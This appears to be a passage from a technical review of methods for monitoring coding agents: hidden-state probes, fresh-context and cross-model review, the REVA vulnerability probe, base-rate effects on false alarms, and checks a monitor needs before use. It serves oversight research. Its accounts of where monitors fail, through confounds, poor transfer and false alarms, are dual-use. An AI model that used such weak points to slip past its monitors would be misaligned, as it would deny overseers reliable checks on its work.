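Wiryadi points out that the most widely used coding agents run on closed models. Outside users of those agents can therefore probe only a second model.

### Reading the agent's states as it writes

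In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested whether probes can track a program while an agent works on it. They ran two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in mini-swe-agent, a small agent framework. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-Bench Verified, which involve fixing real Python projects, and the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, which also cover other languages. With up to ten attempts per task, they collected 22,714 runs containing 79,480 edits. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

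After each edit, they checked four properties of the program:

- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests (full correctness)
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start (partial correctness)
- whether it breaks a test that passed at the start (regression)

Each label applied until the next edit. They recorded the hidden state at every fifth token the model wrote and trained logistic regression probes at five layers. No task appeared in more than one data split. The table gives the AUC for full correctness.

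| Model and benchmark | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna, Verified | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.649 |
| Laguna, Pro | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.6, Verified | 0.648 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3.6, Pro | 0.664 | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.777 |

Probes on the middle layers worked best. As a control, Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level. The probes' performance on the real labels therefore wasn't just a result of being flexible enough to fit any labels.

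For Qwen3.6 on Pro, the best AUC was 0.84 for partial correctness and 0.79 for regression. Whether the code parses was hard to predict on Verified (best AUC 0.59), where more than 92% of the labels were positive. On Pro, the best AUC for parsing was 0.78, with Laguna, but Laguna's probe already scored 0.76 at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing. The probe may have learned which programming languages often fail to compile. That would also help explain why the parsing probes fell to near chance when moved from one benchmark to the other.

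The full-correctness probes transferred better. Qwen3.6's best AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.77 on Pro and 0.78 on Verified when the probe was trained on the other benchmark, and Laguna's fell from 0.73 to 0.65 and 0.67. The same model wrote the edits in both benchmarks, so this tests transfer to new tasks but not to a new author.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict each label up to 50 steps ahead. These are the approximate AUCs for full correctness with Laguna:

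| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They conclude that the model represents programs it has not yet written, and that this "latent programming horizon" extends about 25 steps. Much of the result could have a simpler explanation. Edits are rare, so the program is often unchanged ten steps later, and a probe that detects only its current state will then predict its future state too. A probe could also do better by recognising easy tasks. That advantage would shrink little with distance, which fits the plateau at 50 steps. A stricter test would use only stretches of a run in which an edit changes the label.

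The AUC at zero steps has a similar problem. Each task starts with failing tests, so every token before the first edit has the label "incorrect". Suppose each run has one edit, exactly halfway through, and half of these edits are correct. A probe that detects only whether the agent has made its edit would then reach

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.83$$

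because two thirds of the incorrect tokens come before the edit, and the remaining third tie with the correct ones. This equals the best value in the layer table. Shuffling the labels can't rule out this explanation, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the stage of the work.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Verified runs, comparing only attempts by the same model at the same task. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden states at the last token the agent had written after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. The average AUC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn, with an AUC of 0.551 for Qwen3.6, was significantly better than chance after correction for multiple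 tests.

For Laguna, the results rule out an AUC of about 0.554 or higher, but a weaker signal may exist. With tasks pooled, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far beat the best Laguna probe by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, that baseline was also at chance.

These results don't contradict those of Silva and colleagues, because predicting how a run will end is harder than judging the current program. But they show that a pooled AUC can come almost entirely from differences between tasks. In the Laguna data, fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC compared two attempts at the same task.

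Prediction may also be harder for stronger agents. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour did worse on stronger models. The same-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The dataset has about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model, so the figure for each model is uncertain.

The accuracy a monitor needs depends on what happens after an alarm. In simulations based on the Laguna runs, stopping suspicious runs after five turns increased the number of tasks solved only when the same-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. A false alarm is harmful there because it discards a run that would have succeeded. If an alarm only sends a finished patch to a reviewer, a much weaker monitor can be useful.

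### Rereading the patch in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the test results, the reasoning and the long history, and lets researchers use the same prompt for fitting the probe and for monitoring. It is still unclear whether a direction learned from supplied code works on the model's own code, and the ranking experiment by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues gave mixed results. A fresh context can also remove useful information, as Campos and colleagues found for Qwen3-Coder.

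The best evidence on separate review sessions comes from written reviews. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) used 30 Korean-language artifacts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model reviewed each artifact three times under each of four conditions, and an automatic matcher compared its findings with the planted errors.

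| Review | F1, all artifacts | F1, code |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

The fresh session given only the artifact did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in the same session was not significant (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the study had reported a clear advantage over both, based on the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two runs.

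Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made the lead over a single review significant (p = 0.043).

Even the remaining difference is hard to interpret because the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the matcher looked for keywords in Korean descriptions and may have missed correct findings in English.

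In Self-Correction Bench, by contrast, models corrected more errors when the same text appeared in the user's turn. Song's study changed more than the position of the text, so it can't show whether the same effect occurs in code review.

### Using a second model

A second model that reads the patch may make different mistakes from the model that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same artifacts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only the artifact to read, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, which was not significantly different from Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. On code, GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% and Claude 40.7%, but there were only ten code artifacts and Song didn't test the difference for significance.

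Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first run, one review by each found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). On the 29 artifacts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

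Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested reviewers that rewrite code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench tasks. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the code and returned a final version of each program. The table shows how many final versions passed.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
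|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' programs, so reviewer skill seems to matter more here than whether the reviewer wrote the code. Codex repaired three of Claude's programs but broke 13 that had passed. A monitor that only raises alarms can't break code. Claude's reviews brought the pass rate of Codex's programs close to that of Claude's own, but Claude may have partly solved the tasks again instead of finding faults.

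A probe on the second model's hidden states can be faster than a written review. Wiryadi's vulnerability probes work this way, although Wiryadi has not tested them on agents' code. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, aim to screen each function as an agent produces it. REVA has four steps:

1. It builds a prompt containing the function, nearby code, warnings from a static analyser (a tool that checks code without running it) and a description of how an attacker might reach that part of the project.
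2. An open-weight model processes the prompt in one forward pass and writes nothing.
3. REVA keeps the hidden states of the function's tokens at four layers.
4. A small network gives more weight to some tokens than others and combines them into a risk score.

Lbath and Amini trained and tested REVA on PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from 651 software projects. PrimeVul pairs each vulnerable function with a harmless version of it. The results therefore concern code from existing projects, and they have not yet tested REVA in a coding agent.

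On 435 test pairs, REVA's best single-model accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected about 60% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless ones. In about three quarters of the pairs, it gave both versions the same label. VulTriage, a detector that calls the same language model several times, reached 59.2% but took about six minutes per function, compared with 1.3 seconds for REVA.

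The hidden states contained information that the models' answers lacked. Lbath and Amini found that asking the models for a verdict on the same prompt was 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than reading their hidden states. Replacing the weighted combination of tokens with a plain average lowered accuracy by about 4 points on validation data, which suggests that the evidence lies in a few tokens. A monitor that averages over a whole patch could lose it.

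REVA's accuracy also fell from 66.2% in cross-validation to 60.0% on the test set, which contains newer code. An agent's code would differ in author as well as date, so REVA may be less than 60% accurate on it.

A second model can't supply any privileged self-knowledge the agent has, but there is little evidence that such knowledge helps in judging finished programs. The second model's skill at reading code is a more practical concern.

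### When faults become rarer

Even a monitor that transfers perfectly can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are faulty, $t$ the share of faulty programs the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of correct programs it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Take a probe that catches 80% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct programs. For every 1,000 programs:

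| Share faulty | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The AUC is the same in both rows. To keep a precision of 84% when only 5% of programs are faulty, the monitor would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8% and still catch 80% of the bugs.

A precision of 30% can still be useful. The monitor would send 135 programs to a reviewer, who would find 40 of the 50 faulty ones. A random 135 programs would include about seven faulty ones. At its test rates, REVA would flag 41% of functions if 5% were vulnerable, and only 7% of those alarms would be right. Its false alarm rate could be lower on ordinary code, because PrimeVul's harmless functions closely resemble vulnerable ones.

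Probabilities from a probe need adjusting too. If the probe estimates a probability $p$ that a program is faulty, and the share of faulty programs changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a program has an estimated 50% chance of being faulty when 40% of programs are faulty, that estimate should drop to about 7% when 5% are faulty. This correction assumes that correct and faulty programs each keep the same distribution of scores. A change of author can alter both distributions, in which case only new labelled examples will help.

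Checking a run more often also makes a false alarm more likely. If the monitor scores a correct program at each of 52 steps, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise at least one in 99.6% of runs. Scoring only after each of two edits reduces this to 19%. Real errors within a run will be correlated, so the first figure is probably too high, but the false alarm rate should still be measured per run.

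### Checking a monitor before use

Combining code from different origins in one test can make a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose the test has equal numbers of repository functions, 5% of them faulty, and agent edits, 40% of them faulty. A probe that detects only who wrote the code would reach an AUC of 0.75. Each origin therefore needs its own test:

| What to test | Source of examples | What to check |
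|---|---|---|
| Repository code by people | Functions before and after a bug fix | Whether length alone gives the same ranking |
| The agent's own edits | Edits labelled by running the project's tests | Whether the probe ranks different attempts at the same task |
| Edits by other agents | The same tests, with one agent left out of training | Whether accuracy drops for the unfamiliar agent |
| Tool output | The same edit with and without a test result in the context | Whether the score follows the message instead of the code |

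Developers should also set the threshold separately for each origin. Estimating a false alarm rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 correct programs from that origin. Agents and projects change, so they should repeat the check when they update the model, the prompt or the tools.

Tests of a monitor should use only information available at the time of the alarm. For example, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor of agent failure had an AUC of 0.63 when applied a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when applied at a fixed turn, after seeing a similar amount. Finding the quarter point requires knowing the run's final length, which itself helps predict failure.

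The monitor should also outperform methods that need less compute. Di Cicco compared a probe with a baseline based on prompt length, and developers should compare an agent monitor with similar baselines based on the number of steps and the task's past failure rate. They should also use the code's likelihood as a baseline, testing both high and low likelihood as signs of a fault, because faulty code is sometimes more probable than correct code.

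When a project has tests, a monitor is useful mainly for catching the faults they miss. To measure how well it does this, developers can run a larger set of tests on patches that pass the existing ones and count how many of the newly exposed faults the monitor had flagged.
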